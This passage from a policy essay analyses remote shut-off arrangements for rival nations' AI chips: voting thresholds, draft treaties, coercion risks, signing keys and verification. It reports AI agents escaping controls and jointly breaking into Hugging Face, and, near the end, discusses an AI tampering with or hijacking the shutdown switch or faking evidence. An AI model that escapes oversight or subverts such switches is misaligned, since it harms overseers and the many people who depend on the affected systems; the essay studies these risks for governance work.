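Most alarms will probably be false, so even a low rate of wrongful shutdowns can add up to many of them. If one alarm in 100 is real, then 10,000 alarms produce about 392 wrongful shutdowns and 4 missed ones under the "either" rule, compared with 4 wrongful and 36 missed under the "both" rule. A government should therefore prefer "either" to "both" only if it thinks a missed shutdown is more than 12 times as harmful as a wrongful one. It might well think so, especially late in a deal like Plan A, since Forethought expects the race after a collapse to be much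 faster. Requiring any three of five to agree would produce about one wrongful shutdown and six missed ones, fewer of each than "both".

These figures are based on the assumption that the accused government judges its own case honestly. That may be reasonable when a private company has cheated without its government's knowledge. But a government that is itself cheating won't vote to shut itself down. The "both" rule then misses every real violation, and the "either" rule in effect lets the rival decide alone.

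### When keyholders vote in blocs

Five keyholders do well in the table because it assumes they make their mistakes independently. But real governments share intelligence, owe each other favours and dislike voting against allies. Suppose the keyholders are the United States, China, one close ally of each and one neutral state, that someone has accused China, and that three votes still cause a shutdown.

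| How they vote | Wrongful shutdown | Missed shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All five judge separately | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| Each ally copies its patron, and both patrons judge honestly | 0.12% | 10.4% |
| China's pair always votes no, and America's pair judges honestly | 0.04% | 36% |
| China's pair always votes no, and America's pair always votes yes | 2% | 20% |

If China's pair always votes no, a shutdown needs all three other votes. Two of those rest on a single American judgement, so this amounts to requiring both America and the neutral state to agree. If America's pair always votes yes, the neutral state alone decides, and both rivals have strong reason to bribe or threaten it. A bloc of three allies would be worse still, because it could order a shutdown by itself. Wrongful shutdowns would then be more than 250 times as common as with five separate judges.

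Keyholders can also make the same mistake without being allies. If 1% of harmless events produce a forged record or a misleading satellite image that convinces every keyholder, at least 1% of harmless events will lead to a wrongful shutdown, however many governments vote. Adding a keyholder helps only if it has its own evidence.

### MIRI's Off Switch and draft agreement

Governments can build the means to stop AI development before they agree on whether to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for monitoring advanced AI and restricting it on demand. A "Halt" would be a worldwide moratorium carried out with that infrastructure, possibly lasting decades. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a Halt. They argue that even people who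 aren't worried about losing control of AI should want an Off Switch, since it would also help against terrorism and international instability.

They rate the risk of war as low with an Off Switch and a Halt, and high if states rely on threats of sabotage. These ratings are their own judgements, but their reason for doubting that sabotage threats would remain stable is a good one. Security at AI laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. They concede that an Off Switch would be hard to build and would not be a complete strategy.

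*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets out who would have the authority to order a shutdown. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would handle the monitoring, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

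The limits on training use a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |

Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a stricter limit of 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit slightly below what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, to allow for better algorithms. They also want to restrict research into such algorithms, because they expect the number of operations needed for a given ability to fall to a third each year.

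Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility. The owners keep their chips, and big data centres can stay where they are. States update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Consolidating the chips makes them easier to watch. Scher and colleagues add that it would also make them easier to disable if a country kept violating the agreement.

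Under the draft, either of the two leading governments can block a medium-sized training run, because its inspector can refuse to sign. But a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site and a finding that someone has broken the agreement both require the council's consensus. The council's rules make no exception for a member under suspicion, so Washington would need Beijing's vote to inspect a hidden Chinese data centre.

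As a last resort, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" without a vote. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies the state should try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The other states promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto any criticism of their own attacks.

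An attack on a Chinese site would therefore need fewer votes than an inspection of it. Scher and colleagues are open about force because they consider the threat essential to the agreement and think no treaty could prevent a state from doing what it believed its security required. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the milder step should be harder to take. A government that couldn't get an inspection would have to choose between doing nothing and using force on weaker evidence.

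#### The same treaty with a larger council

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids some of this. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council has 15 members with one vote each: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority can order an inspection, so neither Washington nor Beijing can block one alone.

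The default for training also differs. A proposed medium-sized run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can keep extending its review and the country can appeal against excessive delay. In the later draft, a run can't begin until both inspectors sign.

A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must surrender its large groups of chips or permanently disable them. This prevents a state from leaving with those chips in working order, provided that a government determined to leave would cooperate.

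The larger council is fairer to other countries and harder for a suspect to obstruct. But the two countries with most of the world's advanced AI would have to accept being outvoted on their own security, which may be why the later version starts with only those two. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and fewer members can change its terms more quickly.

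### A switch for a determined minority

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, tries to stop powerful states from shielding each other. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most advanced chips into a few secure sites and develop AI there for its members. It would be modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which had a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss. Member governments would regain more of the computing power as conditions became safer, under quotas based on population and need.

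The organisation could punish a member according to how serious its violation was. For a minor violation, it would withhold its most advanced models. For a more serious one, it would withhold all its advanced models, and in the most serious cases it would also cut the member's general computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

The members would have their own powers in case the organisation failed to act or someone captured it. About 30% of them, voting together, could switch off compute remotely. In an extreme case, a state with the means could attack a site alone. The sites would be far from cities to limit deaths from such an attack.

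A low threshold makes it very hard to block a needed shutdown. Suppose any three of ten members can order one, with the same error rates as before. If the members judge separately, they miss only about 0.008% of real violations and wrongly stop compute 0.09% of the time. But if three of them are allies who always vote together, wrongful shutdowns rise to about 2%, which is hardly better than letting one government decide alone. The proposal allows for a threshold above 50%, which would prevent a small bloc from ordering a shutdown by itself but let a larger bloc protect a member that cheats.

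Voting power would also not match ownership of chips, so three countries with almost no compute could shut down machines that the American economy depended on. The quotas would eventually reduce that imbalance, but the United States would have to join while it still had by far the most to lose.

Unilateral attack is a poor safeguard for most members because few of them could carry one out. As with MIRI's draft, only the strongest states could in practice act without a vote.

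### Bargaining under Plan A

Under Plan A, countries decide what to prohibit by bargaining, without a council or voting rule. In its scenario, a dispute arises in 2031 over AI that learns continuously on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem with a Chinese company's work, but American regulators want a ban. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, and they "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to American companies too. Over time, countries prohibit whatever most of them consider unsafe, with their opinions "weighted by bargaining clout".

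*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a critic of the AI Futures Project, calls this only half a deal because it explains how the two countries would watch and destroy each other's compute, but not how they would settle a disagreement before reaching that point. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements, like the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures, are meant to narrow the room for bargaining. Otherwise the stronger side still gets its way, just with better information.

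The omission could also prevent the deal. Leaders in both capitals would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one, a rival able to disrupt their economy. They would want to know in advance what might trigger a shutdown. As with threats of sabotage, that would be unclear, because experts would have to judge the danger, and they often disagree. The critic suspects that the procedure was left out deliberately, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Both might reject one that gave other countries the deciding vote.

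One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had chosen well. They would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed a workable one, and might work on one themselves later. The author argued that open research and the threat to destroy compute would improve on the present even if countries had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure itself made it hard to get anyone to sign.

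Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours another reason for leaving rules open. Once the basic deal exists and AI is advancing slowly, governments can negotiate further limits, for example on extremely persuasive AI. Nobody could write all those rules in 2029, and a treaty meant to cover everything would soon be out of date.

That is a good reason to leave the list of banned practices open, but a weaker reason to have no procedure for disputes, since the countries could agree on a procedure without knowing what they would argue about. The critic may be right that they would never accept a tie-breaking vote, but rivals have accepted detailed procedures without one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in the 1991 START treaty, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. Plan A could adopt deadlines, rights of inspection and limits on temporary shutdowns without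 creating a world regulator.

### From complaint to restart

A workable rule would put several steps between a complaint and a country losing its compute. Each step needs someone who may start it and a default outcome if the parties can't agree. The three proposals contain many of the necessary parts.

#### Notice

A complaint should identify a site and a visible breach. Under MIRI's draft, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a reply.

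Five days may be fine in a world that has already stopped large training runs. In Plan A's fifth year, when an intelligence explosion might take two weeks, five days would use up more than a third of that time. A declared site has staff and instruments on hand, so the rules could reasonably require its owner to answer within hours.

#### Inspection

Either rival should be able to demand an inspection on its own, because a mistaken inspection does far less harm than a mistaken shutdown. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. MIRI modelled its inspections on the convention's, but its later draft requires every council member to agree before one can take place.

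Other parts of the draft would work well with the convention's default. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A limit of 20 inspections per country each year would discourage a rival from using them for harassment or spying. A host's refusal to open the site should itself justify the next step, because otherwise a cheat would lose nothing by refusing.

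#### Partial suspension

A rival might be allowed to suspend one building for three days on its own, while a longer or wider shutdown would need other keyholders to agree. The Multi-Sovereign strategy's rising thresholds use the same principle. MIRI's 30-day emergency changes show how a decision can expire by default.

Letting either rival order a suspension is tolerable when each suspension covers only one building. Suppose a country has 50 declared buildings of equal size and about 50 false alarms a year. At the earlier error rates, this rule would lead to about two wrongful suspensions a year. If each lasted three days, the country would lose about 0.03% of its annual computing. If all of the country's computing were shut down for the same two periods, it would lose 1.6%, and its hospitals and banks couldn't move their work to another building.

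The rival's shutdown orders would need a yearly limit. Otherwise, it could suspend one building after another. The chips and their records should stay in place so that inspectors can find out what happened.

#### Appeal

The suspension should continue during an appeal, because a cheat would otherwise appeal just to keep training. The owner therefore needs a quick ruling. If the panel misses its deadline, the suspension should end.

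Governments should choose the panel's members and their replacements before any dispute. The World Trade Organization's appeals body became unable to hear new cases in December 2019 after the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. If a rival could empty the panel in the same way, appeals would go undecided, which would favour the owner if the suspension then ended by default and the accuser if it continued. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would reduce the incentive to block appointments.

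#### Restoration

Under MIRI's draft, a Protective Action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the owner surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The draft sets no fixed end date. An attacker that sat on the council might also be able to veto the certification.

For a temporary shutdown, the safer default is for the chips to restart on a set date unless enough keyholders vote to extend the shutdown. This is simple with an ordinary switch. With a dead-man switch, somebody has to sign new licences before the chips can restart, and an accuser that has lost its case may refuse. The accuser can't leave signed licences with a neutral party beforehand, because in Petrie's design each licence works only for a random number that the chip has just produced.

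A neutral party with its own signing key could solve this. The chips would run only with signatures from two of three parties: the owner, the rival and the neutral party. The rival and the neutral party could stop the chips over the owner's objections, and the owner and the neutral party could restart them without the rival's consent. The rival could still order short suspensions through a separate switch on the building. But the neutral party would decide every serious dispute, and if its connection failed, the rival could stop all the owner's chips by refusing to sign.

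## Coercion, false alarms and growing dependence

A government that can shut off a rival's chips to prevent forbidden AI training can also threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or territory. A treaty would outlaw such a threat, but the government would still be able to carry it out. States have already used other shared systems to coerce other countries, and the reactions of the countries exposed to this pressure suggest how a shut-off right might affect relations between the United States and China.

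### How shared systems become weapons

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how states exploit the networks that carry the world's money and information. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic to learn what its adversaries are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to cut adversaries off from the network (the chokepoint effect).

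One example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. It served about 11,000 institutions by 2016. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was building. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. When Western governments later considered disconnecting Russian banks over Ukraine, the Russian prime minister threatened a response "without limits", and Russia took an interest in a payment system that no government could control.

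A shut-off treaty would create both effects on purpose, since inspectors would watch the data centres and the rival could shut the centres down. SWIFT is a discouraging precedent because its founders only wanted faster and safer messages, and governments later used it for coercion. But that power was one-sided because Iran couldn't disconnect American banks, whereas a country whose chips were shut off under a mutual arrangement could shut off the other side's in return. It could also retaliate in other ways. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* notes that China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, which data centres need, and has already restricted exports.

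Retaliation makes some threats hard to believe. Suppose each side would lose 150 in a full mutual shutdown, on the invented scale of the earlier model, and a tariff concession is worth 5. Nobody would expect a government to lose 150 to gain 5. But if each side loses only 1 for every week that one building is switched off, a government could keep it off for four weeks and still gain 1 overall if the other side then gave in. Small shutdowns are useful against cheating because a government might really order one, which also makes them useful for extortion. Requiring an inspection before any suspension would help, because the government would need at least a plausible complaint.

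Fear of retaliation offers the least protection when the prize is very large. In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might value the island more than all their exposed data centres. They could stop renewing American chip licences just as a blockade began, to disrupt the American response. A treaty can't do much about this, because two countries at war would probably disable each other's compute whatever they had signed. A war over something other than AI would therefore also end the limits on AI.

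### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China has already reacted strongly to a shut-off switch that may not exist. In 2025 the American congressman Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, planned a bill to track exported AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In May he and a Republican colleague introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling.

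On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export controls. The Trump administration had let sales to China resume about two weeks earlier. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025).

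Nvidia then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that no chip should ever have a kill switch. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of 1993 that gave the government a way to read private messages. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. A similar flaw in a chip lock would let the owner train whatever it liked while the rival believed that the lock still worked. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in opposing kill switches, and it objects mainly to secret controls with a single point of failure. A lock with a published design that both governments had examined would not be secret, though a single signing key could still be a weak point.

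Tracking is feasible, at least when the customer cooperates. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. A year later Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool against smuggling, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The idea that the H20 can be shut down remotely remains a suspicion. The regulator published no technical evidence for it, and there is no public report of anyone disabling an H20 from abroad.

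American politics has sustained the suspicion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill of that name and points out that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch. But the bill also tells the Commerce Department to study whether chips need further controls, and these could include a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Both descriptions can be true, and a Chinese official could reasonably worry that a kill switch might be added later.

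Nvidia's statements have not settled the matter either. Its trade association told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and the conversation was about tracking, not shutdown. Still, being less open in public than in private will make it harder for Nvidia to reassure Beijing about anything else.

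China responded by reducing its exposure. Within two weeks of the summons, officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). By November the authorities had told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Nvidia said its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Early in 2026 China blocked imports of the more powerful H200, though it later let some large companies buy it.

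China may have banned Nvidia's H200 chips for reasons other than fear of a hidden switch. Nvidia had already lost much of the Chinese market because of American export controls, and China wanted to build up its own chipmakers. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that experts also saw the ban as a bargaining tactic. Still, the pattern fits Farrell and Newman's expectation that states will try to escape a chokepoint they fear. They describe a similar shift after Washington first cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its American suppliers. Under a shut-off treaty, a state that felt bullied could build hidden compute to escape the switch, so each time the switch was used for extortion, it would become less useful against dangerous AI.

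### Chipmaking machines and American clouds

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The machines cost about $200 million each. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, says the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Bloomberg reported the same ability in May 2024, citing unnamed people. No public demonstration has confirmed it, and there is no known case of its use.

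An invasion switch could reassure Taiwan, because China would gain less by capturing factories full of disabled machines. That may be why it has caused far less controversy than the H20. But a switch that works in an invasion would also work in a trade dispute, so Taiwan has to trust ASML and the Dutch government not to use it that way. China has less to fear from the switch because Dutch export controls already prevent it from buying these machines. A Chinese company, SMEE, is trying to develop alternatives, but its machines are still generations behind.

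Europeans worry that Washington could order American cloud companies to suspend customers' accounts. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The companies can certainly suspend accounts, but the cause of Khan's loss of access is disputed, and the feared cut-off of a whole European country has not happened.

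The court later decided to replace its Microsoft software with a German alternative. France's defence ministry has hired the French company Mistral to develop military AI and keep the data on French servers. But ending dependence on American companies can be difficult. Just Security reports that Canada committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, yet American cloud companies still operate important sites there. If friendly countries dislike this dependence on the United States, China will need much stronger guarantees before accepting it.

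### Who would lose more from a mutual shutdown?

A critic of the AI Futures Project suggests that China could sign the deal in order to trigger a mutual shutdown. If the American economy relied more heavily on AI chips than China's did, the shutdown would hurt the United States more, and China could come out ahead. An American politician who foresaw this would refuse to sign.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a mutual shutdown would cut American output by 8% and Chinese output by 3%. Both countries would be poorer, so either would want a shutdown only if it valued harm to its rival. China would gain if it valued each percentage point of American loss at more than three-eighths of a point of its own output. The United States would have to value each point of Chinese loss at more than two and two-thirds points of its own. Most governments do not value harm to a rival that highly, but two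 countries competing for military dominance might well accept a loss to impose a larger one.

It is hard to say which economy a shutdown would hurt more. America has far more compute, but Chinese policymakers have prioritized AI adoption in industry, so China may come to rely heavily on a smaller number of chips. The critic also points out that China leads in making batteries, industrial robots and electricity, which would be an advantage after a shutdown if those industries could run without AI. In Plan A's later years, each government would also be able to destroy the other's robots and chip factories, and China might then have more to lose.

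America would also be tempted to invent a violation, though the critic considers only China's temptation. By Forethought's figures, mutual destruction would restore America's ten-to-one lead in compute. An American government that regretted letting China catch up might consider that worth an economic crisis. Because China could hope to gain economically relative to America, and America could hope to regain its lead in AI, each would have reason to suspect the other of inventing a violation.

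The treaty could try to equalise the losses. In the example, the United States could expose only three-eighths of its compute, so that each country stood to lose 3% of its output. China would be unlikely to accept that. If it had a 60% chance of catching and punishing American cheating, the average penalty would fall from 4.8% to 1.8% of output. The United States would also have five-eighths of its compute beyond China's reach, which would be ample for a forbidden project.

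### Telling a real alarm from a false one

Nuclear powers can watch for missiles with radar, and each knows that the others can too. The critic asks how well deterrence would work if the only warning of an attack came from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. Signs of a dangerous advance in AI are open to similar disagreement. One laboratory might see a new training method as a step towards superintelligence, while another sees a modest gain in efficiency.

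Suppose one suspicious event in 100 is a real danger, and a warning system recognises 80% of real dangers. A good instrument wrongly flags 2% of harmless events, while a disputed expert judgement wrongly flags 30%. The table gives the probability that the danger is real after one warning and after a second, independent one.

| Source of the warning | After one warning | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Good instrument | 29% | 94% |
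| Disputed judgement | 3% | 7% |

In the earlier model, a holder that could prevent harm of 200 but would lose 50 through retaliation needed to be more than 25% sure that the danger was real. A single reading from the good instrument would be enough to pass that threshold, but two separate panels of worried experts would leave the holder far below it, even if the danger were real.

Instruments can fail too. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. Ground radar detected nothing. Petrov knew roughly what an attack should look like, but an officer warned of an intelligence explosion might not, because nobody has seen one. Forethought has suggested letting AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which would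 remove the officer who might notice that the warning made no sense.

A government could also use doubtful evidence as a pretext for a shutdown it wanted for another reason. If China shut down American data centres and said it was stopping a dangerous experiment, Washington might never learn whether Beijing believed that. The critic thinks both governments would foresee this and expect the switch to be used for other purposes.

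A treaty can reduce the problem by relying on visible breaches that instruments detect well, such as a disabled monitor or chips missing from a declared site. But a breach may be harmless, and the rules may not cover a dangerous discovery. If researchers found a way to build superintelligence with ordinary permitted equipment, the rival would have strong reasons to act but no agreed right to do so.

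#### Stop first or check first?

OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A monitoring system now alerts OpenAI staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

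Stopping the machines by default when an alarm is raised makes sense if the company that raises it also owns them, because the company loses some work if the alarm is false and has no reason to invent one. Between rival states, the same rule would let either government halt the other's work by raising more alarms than anyone could check in time. Checking before stopping would prevent that but give a government that really was cheating longer to finish. A compromise would be to pause large training runs immediately and leave customer services running during the investigation. The switch would then have to distinguish between the two, or they would have to run in separate buildings.

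### Shutdowns that no government intended

Even a sound agreement could fail because of one person. The critic imagines Chinese leaders worrying that a senile or unstable American president might trigger the destruction of both countries' compute, especially since it would be quick and bloodless. Leaders might be less afraid to order such an attack than a nuclear one. Requiring the consent of a second official, or of the legislature, would protect against a rash order. It would also slow a justified order and give a cheat more people to persuade or bribe.

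Accidental damage to internet cables might also stop data centres that need a licence from another continent. About 97% of internet traffic between continents travels through roughly 300 cables. In 2008, as Farrell and Newman recall, an anchor cut two of them near Egypt, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their internet connections. A terrorist group or a third country might cut cables on purpose, hoping that each rival would blame the other.

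#### Stolen and lost keys

With a dead-man switch, someone who steals the rival's signing key can keep the chips running but can't stop them while the rightful holder keeps signing. The chips' owner therefore has the most reason to steal it. If American spies copied China's key, China could stop signing and believe the American data centres had shut down when they were still training. China couldn't simply issue a new key, because the factory wires the matching key permanently into each chip.

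Losing the key would be just as serious, because every chip would stop once its licence ran out. Keeping several copies protects against loss but gives thieves more targets. Suppose that in any year a thief has a 1% chance of stealing a particular copy and an accident has a 5% chance of destroying it. Keeping three copies instead of one cuts the risk of losing the key from 5% to about 0.01%, but raises the risk of theft from 1% to about 3%. Cryptographers can instead divide the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to sign. The risk of theft is then about 0.03% and the risk of loss about 0.7%.

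#### An AI with its hand on the switch

An AI system might interfere with the switch meant to stop it. Forethought warns that a state breaking the deal could use millions of AIs with expert-level skills to look for weaknesses in the monitoring and shutdown equipment. It proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse this kind of work, but concedes that people strengthening the equipment need to study the same weaknesses. An AI that had escaped human control could also run the same search.

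An AI might also try to use the switch. If it gained control of China's signing system, it could stop American data centres, including any that were helping to fight it. Or it could send China false evidence of an American breach to get the Chinese government to shut them down. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it plausible that AI agents could attack another organisation's computers, though a government's signing system should be much better protected.

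The best defence is to keep the signing equipment simple, physically isolated and under the control of people who check the evidence in person, but that would rule out automatic shutdown. Governments would have to decide whether they were more afraid of an AI acting faster than their officials could or of one taking over an automatic switch.

### When hospitals and armies rely on the chips

Just Security says AI is becoming part of power grids, health care, finance, logistics and defence. NVIDIA lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the machines that contain its processors. A treaty limited to data centres would not affect the processor inside a scanner, but it could still stop the remote computers a hospital had come to rely on to interpret the scans. Patients might die because of a secret project they knew nothing about.

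Greater dependence makes a shutdown a heavier punishment but makes the holder less willing to impose it, so deterrence can become stronger or weaker. The next table uses the earlier model, with the same harm from a rival's breakout (200) and the same mix of strong and weak evidence when a rival cheats. It assumes that a shutdown and the retaliation for it harm each side equally.

| Loss to each side | Confidence the holder needs | Chance that it acts | Cheat's expected loss |
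|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | More than 25% | 70% | 35 |
| 100 | More than 50% | 40% | 40 |
| 150 | More than 75% | 40% | 60 |
| 200 | Impossible to reach | 0% | 0 |

Growing dependence strengthens the deterrent up to a point. Beyond that point, the threat is no longer credible, because no evidence would persuade the holder of the shut-off right to accept the damage. Public pressure could make this happen sooner. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to relax export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying most of the economy.

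Military dependence is even more dangerous. If a country's air defences or logistics ran on chips that a rival could shut off, its generals could not tell whether a shutdown was a penalty for cheating or the start of an attack. They might strike before the effects spread. A state can avoid this by running its military systems on chips the rival can't shut off, but the rival would then have to trust it not to use those chips for forbidden training.

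### Making a shutdown less harmful

#### Exempting essential services

The treaty could put hospitals, electricity grids and air-traffic control on chips that nobody may switch off. But even a small exemption would become large as compute grew. Suppose the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year for five years, and the treaty exempts 5% of it. A country with a third of the world's compute would then have exempt chips with 1.6 times the compute the whole world had at the start. By the AI Futures Project's rule relating compute to speed, it could finish an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year in about 37 weeks.

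The exemption would be safer if the chips were scattered among small sites without the fast cabling that large training runs need. Inspectors could also give hospitals longer licences instead of permanent ones. A 30-day licence would give a hospital time to make other arrangements, and a government that tried to hide a project there would eventually lose the chips. But the government would still have a month, nearly as long as the explosion might take with all the country's compute.

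#### Partial and temporary shutdowns

Switching off one building in 50 would harm few people, because operators could move important services elsewhere, but it would also be a weak punishment. If all 50 buildings together are worth 150 to a country, permanently losing one would take away about 3, which won't discourage a government that expects to gain 50 by cheating. A partial shutdown can still stop a forbidden training run if the rival chooses the right building. If the cheating state spread the run across many sites, the rival would have to shut down many at once, which would harm more of the other users.

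#### Delay

Three days' warning would let a hospital transfer its work. In the deal's first year, when an explosion might take 27 weeks, that would use up less than 2% of the time to stop it. By the fifth year, it would use up 20%. Hospitals would probably want longer warnings as they came to rely on AI, but the rival would need shorter ones. A fixed delay that both governments found reasonable at the signing could make the threat useless a few years later.

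#### Independent backups

After the 1973 oil crisis, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency oil reserves. Just Security recommends similar arrangements for AI among friendly states, with guaranteed access and spare capacity. Rivals could each keep their own reserve of compute for essential services, separate from the chips at risk.

Backups reduce what a cheat stands to lose, but they also make the other side more willing to order a shutdown. In the last table, cutting each side's loss from 150 to 50 lowers the cheat's expected penalty from 60 to 35 but raises the chance of a shutdown from 40% to 70%. For a secret project worth 500 if nobody interrupts it, the average net gain from cheating falls from 240 to 115. Backups on both sides therefore strengthen the deterrent in this example, but cheating is still too attractive, so the parties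 would also need better evidence.

The result holds only if the reserve is useless for the forbidden training. Plan A's cold storage would not meet this condition, because each country would keep about as much compute as it had when the deal began. A safer backup would be small, separate machines running older models, and people who could do the work themselves. Hospitals, for example, would have to keep enough radiologists in practice to read the scans without AI, and pay them even in years when nobody used the switch.

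## A data centre that both rivals can trust

Better evidence would make a shut-off right safer, and two rivals could produce some of that evidence in a jointly trusted data centre, which both would build and guard. In its most limited form, the centre would only check what each state says about its own AI work, without developing any AI. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya suggests that the checking equipment might fit in just three server racks.

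Suppose China declares that a cluster in Inner Mongolia was used all month to answer customers' questions and not to train any models. American officials would like to check this by examining the model, the software and the conversations. China can't allow that, because the officials might copy the model's weights. A machine could do this instead, but China would suspect an American machine of leaking secrets, and the United States would suspect a Chinese one of giving false results. Each would have the same doubts about the other's software and guards.

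### Why neither side can simply supply the machine

The quickest solution would use enclaves, a feature of some existing chips that hides a calculation even from the chip's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how outsiders can check an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As software loads, the chip fingerprints each layer and signs a report listing the fingerprints. Before sending in data, each user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expected. As with Petrie's chip licences, a fresh random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

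Users of an enclave don't have to trust each other's verdicts, but they all have to trust its manufacturer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, names enclaves as one of two possible foundations for checking AI agreements. But the H100's protections don't cover physical attacks, and Cankaya doubts that rivals would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a signed report is only as useful as the authority that verifies it. A coalition could set up a shared authority, but that is easier for allies than for Washington and Beijing.

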